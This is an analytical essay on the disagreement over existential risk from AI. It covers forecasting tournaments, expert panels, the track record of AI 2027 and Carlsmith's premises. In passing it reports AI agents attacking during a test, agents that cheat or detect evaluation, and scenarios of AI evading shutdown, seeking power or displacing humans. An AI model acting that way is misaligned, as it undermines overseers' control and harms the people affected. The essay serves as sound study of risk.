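| Concerned participants | 25% | 4% to 65% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

By the end, the most worried skeptic still gave a lower estimate than the least worried concerned participant. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because of how governments and the public were reacting to AI risk, rather than because of anything a skeptic had said. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians had begun to talk about regulation. The skeptics did not generally become more concerned, as their median estimate rose slightly while their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

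Compared with Field's correlation, this is better evidence that people can know the arguments thoroughly and remain skeptical. Rosenberg and colleagues found that each group could summarize the other's case well. But the study offers only limited evidence about AI researchers, since most of the skeptics were forecasters with no special knowledge of the technology. The institute also chose people because they disagreed strongly and left out everyone in between, so the result doesn't show how common either view is.

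The study also defines existential catastrophe narrowly, as extinction or a collapse in which the population stays below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A permanent takeover by machines that left people alive would not count. One concerned participant lowered their estimate partly by moving probability from catastrophe to this kind of takeover. The skeptics may therefore think a permanent loss of control is more likely than their 0.12% figure suggests.

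These skeptics were also more worried than LeCun. One told the others, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." The institute also asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median skeptic said 1%, eight times the skeptics' figure for existential catastrophe, and the median concerned participant said 32%. Skeptics seem to find mass death much easier to imagine than extinction, partly because some people live in places that are hard to reach.

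### What would change their minds?

The participants and the institute came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of which would have an answer by 2030. They judged each question by how much its answer would change a forecast on average, weighting each possible answer by its likelihood. Whether a flying saucer will land on the White House lawn is a poor crux because nobody expects it to happen, even though a landing would change many minds.

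Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of a fairly good one. A concerned participant puts the risk at 25% and thinks that some event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, the estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%. The average is still 25%, as it must be for somebody whose beliefs are consistent:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

But the answer would move the estimate by 7.5 percentage points on average. At least half of the people in each group had a question whose answer would move the estimate by about that much.

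The groups had different questions, so an answer that reassured or alarmed one would often leave the other unmoved. Concerned participants mostly wanted to know how alignment research would go, while skeptics wanted to know whether lethal technologies would appear and whether anyone would observe a real AI seeking power in harmful ways. Both groups also said they would learn a lot from seeing their own peers change their minds. That is reasonable if the peers are well informed, but it also helps explain why the camps are stable, since each member can be waiting for the others to change their minds first.

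One of the best shared cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Skeptics would worry more if a group found this, because they trust demonstrations more than theory, and concerned participants would worry less if none did. But on average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opposing participants only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

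The Hugging Face attack was the kind of real-world event that the skeptics had asked for, but it does not settle this crux, because an attack by agents trying to pass a test does not show that AI can survive and spread without human help. The institute asked experts and forecasters again in late spring 2026, this time about an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity, as Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* reports. They answered before the attack, so their answers cannot show whether the attack changed anyone's mind.

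Progress in many AI capabilities turned out to be a poor crux, as did AI's effect on the economy in the next few years. Much of the public argument between the two camps is about whether the graphs of AI progress will keep rising, but participants could find out in 2030 who was right about that and still disagree about existential risk almost as much as before.

### Powerful AI and AI in charge

One reason is that both groups already expected AI to become much more capable. The institute defined powerful AI as AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of cognitive work. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that such AI will exist by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

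Suppose that only powerful AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is then the chance that powerful AI arrives multiplied by the chance that it causes a catastrophe if it does. Dividing the final medians gives the second number for each group:

- concerned participants: 20% / 88% = 23%
- skeptics: 0.12% / 90% = 0.13%

The concerned group's overall risk estimate is 167 times the skeptics', and about 170 times when both groups assume that powerful AI will arrive this century. Agreeing that it will arrive therefore doesn't narrow the gap.

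Dividing medians like this isn't strictly valid, because the person with the median risk may not be the person with the median forecast for powerful AI. Suppose three people put the risk at 1%, 10% and 20%, and the chance of powerful AI at 50%, 100% and 40%. Dividing the medians gives 10% / 50%, or 20%, but dividing each person's own numbers gives 2%, 10% and 50%, whose median is 10%. Still, this is extremely unlikely to explain a factor of 170. To share the concerned group's 23%, a skeptic at 0.12% would have to give powerful AI only a 0.5% chance of arriving by 2100, and at least half the skeptics put that chance at 90% or more.

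The groups disagreed much more about what happens after powerful AI arrives. The institute asked when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future and have as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450.

A simple model shows how much these dates could explain. Suppose each group thinks displacement is equally likely in every year until it happens. If the median date is m years after 2023, the chance of displacement by 2100, 77 years later, is

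1 − 2^(−77/m)

| | Median date | Displacement by 2100 | Catastrophe by 2100 | Catastrophe if AI displaces humans by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned participants | 2045 | 91% | 20% | 22% |
| Skeptics | 2450 | 12% | 0.12% | 1% |

The last column assumes that every catastrophe requires displacement first. On these assumptions, timing accounts for a factor of about eight in the gap between the groups, and the danger of displacement accounts for a factor of about 21. The result depends heavily on how likely skeptics think displacement by 2100 is. If they put the chance at only 1%, their estimate of the danger given displacement would be 12%, about half the concerned group's, and timing would explain nearly all of the gap.

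The groups' longer-range forecasts also suggest that timing matters.

| Question | Skeptics | Concerned participants | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 167 |
| AI kills more than 60% of people before 2100 | 1% | 32% | 32 |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |

Severe harm here means extinction, the loss of half the population, or very low human well-being. The last question covers a longer period and milder outcomes, so we can't attribute the whole change to the longer period. But the second question also covers outcomes short of extinction, and the groups were still far apart on it. Many of the skeptics apparently think AI could go very badly, but not in the lifetime of anyone now alive.

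The skeptics' date of 2450 is for AI displacing humans in power, not for the arrival of superintelligence. Someone who thinks people will keep control of very intelligent machines will give a late date for displacement, even if they expect those machines soon. So part of the apparent disagreement about timing may be about control. The Forecasting Research Institute says it would like to explain why the skeptics expect such a long delay between powerful AI and displacement. Some of the skeptics argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people.

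### Different pictures of how the world works

Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that the two groups also started from different assumptions about history. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, which makes the sudden end of humanity unlikely. The concerned participants started from the extinction of other species when humans arrived, including large mammals on most continents. Both starting points have a basis in history, and the groups disagree about which history AI will resemble. The concerned participants were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps.

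Temperament may partly explain the disagreement. The institute noticed that the skeptics spent longer on each question and met more of their deadlines. Early readers of its report guessed that the concerned group would score higher on openness to new experience. Nobody has tested this, and a difference in personality would not show which group is right.

In *Why They Disagree* (December 2025), Nghi Truong, Phanish Puranam and Özgecan Koçak used several language models to break down discussions of AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast into definitions, factual claims, claims about cause and effect, and moral judgments. They found little disagreement about moral values. On existential risk, speakers differed mainly over cause and effect, particularly whether a complex system's behavior follows from its design or emerges in ways its designers cannot foresee.

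One podcast's guests do not represent AI researchers as a whole, and language models may sort arguments into neater categories than the speakers intended. But the division closely resembles Field's distinction between tools and agents. It also separates LeCun, who draws the comparison to jet aircraft, from Yudkowsky and Soares, who describe AI systems as grown rather than crafted.

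## Whose predictions have held up better?

The two camps have rarely persuaded each other, but some of their forecasts can now be checked. Since 2022, people who expected fast AI progress have mostly been more accurate than those who expected slow progress, although several of the boldest predictions were wrong.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts in subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group had given to the results AI later achieved.

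| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, superforecasters more than experts. If the four results were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But all four reflect the same improvement in language models. Counting them as a single surprise lowers the ratio to about 2.5, which is probably more accurate.

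The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, the experts by more. The experts seem to have expected more of technology in general, which made their forecasts better than the superforecasters' on AI but worse on climate. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

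Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate, but still didn't beat the trend rule. Many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which suit such rules. Even so, the result gives some support to extending METR's graph a year or two ahead, and little to overriding a trend based on expertise.

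The superforecasters had also put the chance of extinction from AI at about an eighth of the AI experts' figure, but their errors on shorter-term questions don't show that this estimate was too low. The institute checked whether the more accurate participants held different views about long-term risks, and found correlations close to zero, none of them statistically significant. This test is weak, because the accuracy score combines AI questions with questions on hydrogen and on nuclear weapons, and there were too few AI questions to score AI forecasting well by itself. More questions will be resolved in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists.

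### The expert panel

In 2025 the institute began surveying a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts were for much slower progress than AI company leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence imply. The panel is therefore a fair test of the view that progress will be fast but slower than those warnings imply, and its first short-range forecasts were too low.

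In a late 2025 survey, the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. But the set had only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out under the post. The four best earlier models had solved one each and GPT-5.2 solved five, so it reached the 2030 forecast by solving only four more.

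The panel did little better on time horizons. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, when the record was 1.5 hours, it forecast the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes, somewhat below the 4 hours that Naam gives. If the horizon has since doubled only every 196 days, the slowest rate METR has fitted, it will be about seven hours at the end of December, twice the median forecasts. The median expert did not expect eight hours until 2030. Superforecasters expected it in 2028, so they were less skeptical than the experts on this question.

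The panel's dates for AGI are still late. The experts and superforecasters both gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The definition is strict, since the system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

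Panelists are slowly raising their expectations. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, they rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Researchers in AI Impacts' surveys have also raised their expectations.

### Forecasters who fear AI

No similar panel exists for concerned researchers, but a survey by the website AI Digest, which asked 421 people to forecast AI progress in 2025, comes close. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that machines better than people at every task would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction, and half expected such machines by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their forecasts with the results.

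| Question | When they forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
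| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

They predicted benchmark scores well, but their task was easier than that of the tournament's participants. They were forecasting one year ahead instead of three, and OpenAI's o3 raised the best FrontierMath score to 24% around the time they answered.

The forecasters' biggest error was to underestimate revenue by half. Ajeya Cotra, who came third, is a researcher now at METR who is concerned about existential risk. She wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts had been somewhat too high for benchmarks and much too low for revenue. Revenue roughly measures how useful customers find AI, so this result counts against the idea that AI is improving only on tests.

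Even within this group, people's timelines for advanced AI did not predict how accurate their forecasts were. Those who expected it after 2030 did slightly better than those who expected it sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. Epoch AI suggests this is because someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still have long timelines, if they think benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards general intelligence.

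### How *AI 2027* is doing

*AI 2027*, a scenario of an intelligence explosion published in April 2025, contains many numbers that can be checked against real events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) compares the pace of real progress with the pace in the scenario. For example, the scenario had a leading company reach a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI was valued at that level in October, about six months after publication, roughly a third of the predicted pace.

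OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. Scores on SWE-bench Verified reached 74.5% by mid-2025, below the predicted 85%. The authors also thought AI was speeding up research less than they had predicted, and they put the overall pace of progress at about 65% of the scenario's. At that rate, the intelligence explosion would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or from mid-2028 to mid-2030 if growth in computing power and staff slows as they expect.

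The authors graded their own predictions, so their choices affect the result. If they had weighted all 15 predictions equally, the mean pace would have been 75% and the median 84%, but seven of the predictions were about computing power and they didn't want those to dominate. The pace for time horizons is 104% against one version of their forecast and 66% against the graph they first published, which contained an error. An outside review on the blog Second Thoughts pointed out that the pace for AI's speedup of research was only 17%. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, replied that this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of how useful AI already was in early 2025.

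Their headline figure is the least favorable of the three averages, so they don't seem to be flattering themselves. Self-grading is a bigger problem for the predictions without numbers, most of which they marked as on pace. For instance, they predicted that there would be no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 unless users provoked them. They list Grok's "MechaHitler" episode as only a potential counterexample because users had partly prompted it, but a skeptic might have marked the prediction wrong.

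The authors' dates have moved both earlier and later. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland recalls that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2027 when they began writing in early 2024, and that it had moved later by the time they published. The later forecasts in the table are for two narrower milestones. An automated coder is AI that a company would keep even if it had to give up all its human software engineers. A superhuman AI researcher is AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

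| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | AGI | 2027 |
| Around the end of 2025 | Automated coder | late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) attribute the April change to METR's new data and to how impressive they found Claude Opus 4.6. The November change is larger. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the roughly twofold speedup at Anthropic. If so, AI's contribution is five months ahead of the scenario, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development.

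That revision depends on METR's estimate, and Anthropic redacted the most important evidence for it as proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The estimate also surprised people who already worried about AI, because it was higher than they had predicted. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, for example, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz.

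### Predictions by individuals

Individual predictions are harder to compare fairly, because people on both sides have made many and readers remember the striking ones. The predictions in the table are specific enough, or nearly specific enough, to check. They are about the speed of progress, and some of the people who made them take no side on existential risk.

| Who | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
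| **Expected slower progress** | | |
| 80 AAAI fellows, 2016 | No superintelligence within ten years | Right |
| Nate Silver, 2025 | AI needs 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters | Wrong on present evidence |
| A forum skeptic, 2025 | AI still not "meaningfully self-improving" at the end of 2027 | Open |
| **Expected faster progress** | | |
| Tyler Cowen, 2025 | AI matches top human forecasters in one to two years | Right, or very nearly |
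| Daniel Kokotajlo, 2021 | AI first beats people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025 | Too slow: it happened in 2022 |
| Elon Musk | AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Wrong |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Powerful AI by early 2027 | Open |

The fellows' forecast in Etzioni's poll was right, but it does not show which camp predicted better, because Russell was among the fellows who made it.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably drawn level with skilled human forecasters on its benchmark. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) withdrew his claim of a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by a statistically insignificant margin, and that four of the professionals beat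 every individual AI.

Kokotajlo's prediction comes from a 2021 blog post, "What 2026 Looks Like", which earned him much of his reputation. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by a co-author of *AI 2027*, calls the post almost entirely right, with three exceptions: AI mastered Diplomacy and the United States restricted chip exports to China sooner than Kokotajlo expected, and the rise in AI-generated propaganda that he predicted did not happen. The propaganda prediction is the most relevant of the three to the debate about risk, because it concerned harm rather than capability.

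AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website, had settled five predictions by September 2026 and graded four as missed, including Musk's. The other three misses were Hinton's prediction about radiologists, Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code, and Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce in 2025. All four people expected too much too soon, and three of them run AI companies, which benefit from such expectations. But the site collects the most attention-grabbing predictions, so its success rate of one in five is weak evidence about more careful forecasters. Its verdicts also depend on wording. It labels Hinton's prediction "Radiologists obsolete", which is a much stronger claim than that AI would read scans as well as radiologists do.

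Many skeptical arguments are hard to score because they include no dates. For instance, LeCun claimed that errors must accumulate in long answers, but he did not say at what length or in what year the systems would fail.

### From benchmarks to extinction

A good record of predicting benchmark scores is weak evidence that a forecaster is right about extinction. Forecasters can extrapolate from past benchmark scores, but they have no past human extinctions to work from. Predicting that humans will survive the year has been right every year so far, and would stay right until the year they went extinct, when no one could score the forecast.

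Waiting does not help much either. Suppose someone gives equal credence to the two final medians from the eight-week debate, a 20% and a 0.12% chance of existential catastrophe by 2100. If the 20% risk is spread evenly over the period, ten years without a catastrophe should lower their credence in that estimate only from 50% to 49%. Hinton's estimate of 10% within ten years is easier to test, but ten safe years would still lower credence in it only from 50% to 47% if the alternative were an estimate of almost no risk.

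Forecasters' demonstrated skill also covers much shorter periods. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. The year 2100 is some 27,000 days away. Accuracy may also vary with the subject. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a study of about a million resolved questions, in which collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened but showed systematic bias in some highly consequential areas.

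The track record of predictions about the speed of AI progress has some bearing on risk if faster progress makes AI more dangerous, and the expert panel thinks it does. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the median expert's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
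|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

An expert who had expected slow progress and became convinced that it was rapid might therefore raise their estimate for 2100 about fivefold. That increase would still leave a typical skeptic from the debate far below the concerned group's 20%. The comparison also depends on what counts as slow. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) objects that even the slowest scenario in the panel's 2025 survey described something close to AGI.

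Other predictions are too vague to test. Mother Jones reports that in November 2026 Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, said there was a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. If nothing happens by May 2027, he may still have been right, since a "reasonable chance" could mean 5% or 30%. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* similarly criticizes Anthropic for not defining powerful AI precisely or saying what should happen before it arrives. The post gives its own definition and puts the chance of such AI by early 2027 at about 6%. The forum skeptic's *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) is also vague, because after METR's report on Anthropic people could argue for years about whether AI was "meaningfully" improving itself.

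Lifland told AXRP that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that detailed ones are valuable even when each detail is improbable. He recalled giving the AI's particular goals in *AI 2027* only about a 10% or 20% chance. Precise wording can also exclude events that forecasters would have wanted to count. The expert panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, 2026, two days after that survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but the order did not count because Anthropic had already released both models.

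## Why is neither side's argument decisive?

Even a perfect forecast of AI progress would not show how dangerous AI is. Skeptics argue that existential risk is low because general intelligence is hard to build, while concerned researchers argue that it is high because capabilities are growing quickly. Both arguments also depend on assumptions about alignment, how much power AI systems will have, and how people will respond, and the evidence for those assumptions is much weaker than the evidence about capabilities.

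### From "AGI is hard" to "the risk is low"

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who helped start Google Brain and co-founded Coursera, made the skeptics' best-known comparison. In 2015 he said he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars, according to Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. He said such AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, and he did not know how to work on it productively. He thought human-level AI would need very different algorithms, pointing out that translation programs had been trained on more paired English and Chinese text than anyone could read in a lifetime and still translated far worse than people.

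AI systems now translate well, although they still need far more text than a person does. Ng may therefore have been right about how differently people learn, but the difference did not delay progress in translation for long. Ng also wrote, in *Chief Scientist at Baidu,Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, that everyone in the field hopes for a breakthrough but "none of us can predict when there will be one". If so, nobody can know that a breakthrough is centuries away.

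Stuart Russell replied to Ng in 2019 in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. He wrote that if astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because nobody could say how long a solution would take. He also thought Ng's Mars analogy was wrong, because nobody is moving billions of people to Mars, while companies are already spending heavily on more capable AI. Russell suggested comparing AI development to a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat.

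A small example shows how waiting adds risk. Suppose superintelligence is equally likely to arrive in 10, 30 or 50 years, and making it safe is equally likely to take 10 or 30 years. People who start now finish in time in five of the six possible cases. If they wait 20 years, they finish in time in only three. A distant arrival helps only if people use the time to prepare, so skeptics who persuaded everyone not to prepare would weaken their own reason for being calm.

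Russell's comparison assumes an asteroid that astronomers have already seen. Richards and colleagues use asteroids to argue the opposite, noting that a large strike could end humanity and has happened before, yet governments spend little on preventing one because the probability is low. The two sides disagree about whether there is already evidence that an AI catastrophe is coming, and neither comparison can settle that.

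Ng's remark about not knowing how to do productive work is harder to dismiss, because engineers in 1850 could not have written useful rules for air traffic control. But the objection is weaker now than it was in 2015, because researchers can study agents that cheat and recognize when they are being tested. Ng himself said in October 2026 that there is important engineering work to do on controlling AI systems, according to NDTV Profit's *A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make* (2026).

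Ng told a US Senate forum in 2023 that the chance of AI causing human extinction was roughly one in 10 million over a century, according to Constantin (2026) in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*. Believing that superintelligence is far off is not enough to justify such a low figure. Someone who gave superintelligence only a 1% chance of arriving this century would still have to put the chance of extinction, if it arrived, at one in 100,000 to reach Ng's figure. That requires an argument that superintelligence would be safe. Ng, like LeCun, expects engineers to make AI safe as they did aircraft, which assumes that people can recover from AI's failures.

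### From "progress is fast" to "catastrophe is likely"

A trend in capabilities does not show where progress will stop. Even if the trend continued to superintelligence, it would show only what a superintelligent system could do. To conclude that such a system could cause a catastrophe, concerned researchers also have to argue that it would have harmful goals and enough power to pursue them.

Researchers who worry about existential risk often cite Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Russell gives the example of a self-driving car, which does not start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17 when it becomes a better driver. The thesis is a good answer to people who expect a sufficiently intelligent machine to become good by itself, but it gives no reason to expect a machine to become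 bad. Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, points out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) that the thesis covers only what is possible in principle, and that in practice some combinations of intelligence and goals may be much more common than others. Which ones are common depends on how developers train their systems.

Russell's argument from instrumental goals gives some reason to expect harmful behavior, but how strong a reason depends on what else the objective contains.

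Concerned researchers also argue that people control the fate of chimpanzees because people are more intelligent, so a more intelligent machine would control the fate of people. Carlsmith, who is concerned himself, calls this argument suggestive but far from airtight. He notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, while people can steer much of how AI develops.

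Richards and colleagues add a case from the Late Devonian, more than 350 million years ago, when spreading plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped to cause a mass extinction. Three-quarters of species disappeared, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants. The example shows that dominance does not require greater intelligence, but it is not very comforting, because it means that something could wipe out a more intelligent species without outwitting it.

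People would also react to early failures. Carlsmith expects AI systems to cause smaller disasters first, such as stealing money or seizing infrastructure, and some of these to lead to recalls, new laws or even bans. Societies have pulled back from profitable technologies that frightened them. Russell reports that the net nuclear capacity added each year from 1991 to 2010 was about a tenth of what it had been just before the Chernobyl accident, though he uses this to argue that developers who ignore risks lose the benefits too.

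Fast progress matters most here, because it leaves less time between a warning and the next, more capable system. Speed makes a catastrophe more likely if alignment is hard and people respond slowly, but it is not evidence that either is true.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith tried to set out every step from capable AI to catastrophe by 2070. He gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

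| By 2070 | Probability | All premises so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can afford to build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans and understands how power works | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
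| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He called the result highly unstable. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his own estimate to more than 10%.

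The table can also test both camps' inferences, because most of the argument about the speed of progress concerns the first premise. If AI of this kind were certain to arrive by 2070, Carlsmith's other numbers would give a risk of 7.9%, only about three points more than before. If its chance of arriving were just 10%, the risk would be 0.8%, which is nearly 80,000 times Ng's figure. Somebody who accepts Carlsmith's values for premises 2 to 6 therefore can't conclude that the risk is negligible just because they expect slow progress, or that it is high just because they expect fast progress.

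This wrongly treats the other probabilities as fixed. If the technology arrives in 2028 instead of 2068, researchers will have less time to solve alignment, which makes the third and fourth premises more likely. Companies are already competing to build agents, so the second premise now looks almost certain. With the first two premises at 100% and the rest unchanged, the result is about 10%.

### How multiplication can mislead

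Arguments with many premises tend to produce low probability estimates. People are reluctant to give any claim more than about 90%, so the estimate depends on how many premises they divide the argument into. Five premises at 90% each give 59%. If somebody splits each premise into two and gives all ten 90%, the same argument gives 35%.

People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true. If AI systems had already caused a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, everyone would know that alignment was difficult and that governments had not responded well enough, so a total loss of control would be more likely than it seems today. Carlsmith mentions both problems, which Yudkowsky calls the multiple stage fallacy. Carlsmith adds that a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false, so the product of their probabilities is a lower bound.

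Multiplying probabilities can also exaggerate the risk, if one lists the things that must go right. Suppose there are five independent safeguards, each with an 80% chance of working. If humanity survives only when all five work, its chance of survival is 0.8 multiplied by itself five times, or 33%, and the risk is 67%. If any one safeguard is enough, the risk is only 0.03%, because all five would have to fail. The camps disagree partly about which calculation is closer to reality. Richards and colleagues describe many checkpoints at which people could stop a dangerous system, while Yudkowsky and Soares describe one attempt in which everything has to work.

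Carlsmith checked his estimate by shortening the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He did not think the check proved much, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the longer version.

Uncertainty about the premises complicates the argument further. Suppose an argument has three premises, and each is equally likely to have a 10% or a 90% chance of being true. The average risk is 12.5%, but the true risk is below 1% in half the cases and 73% in one case out of eight. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates makes this point about a chain of premises like Carlsmith's. His best estimate of the risk of a catastrophe from uncontrolled AGI is about 1.6%, and he thinks it more likely than not that the true risk is under 3%. A skeptic can fairly say that the typical case looks safe. But humanity cannot spread the risk over many worlds,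 so a decision should also give weight to the rare case in which the danger is very high.

### Which history applies?

Many skeptics would start from a base rate, the frequency with which similar predictions came true in the past, and they doubt that a long theoretical argument can justify moving far from it. Concerned researchers reply that no past technology is similar enough to AI to provide a useful base rate.

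Both approaches were presented at the Senate forum in December 2023. Hodan Omaar, a policy analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, argued that new technologies often bring claims that humanity has acquired a power it cannot control (Omaar, in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*). Andrew Ng put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet (Ng, in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*). Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said that general AI systems are different. He recalls telling the forum that people can't use "the same playbook we've used for the last fifty years" (Bourgon, 2023, in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*).

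A record of false alarms is evidence, but it supports only moderate confidence that the next alarm is false. Under a rule from the mathematician Laplace, an event that has happened 0 times in n trials has a 1/(n + 2) chance of happening on the next one. After 100 false alarms about new technologies, that chance is about 1%. Reaching Ng's one in 10 million this way would take about 10 million false alarms. The record is also biased, because nobody would be alive to count a true alarm about extinction.

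Concerned researchers have a reference class too, the species that died out after humans arrived. Using it is in tension with their claim that AI is unprecedented. The class also shows the effects of only one species, since Richards and colleagues know of no other that drove a less intelligent species to extinction.

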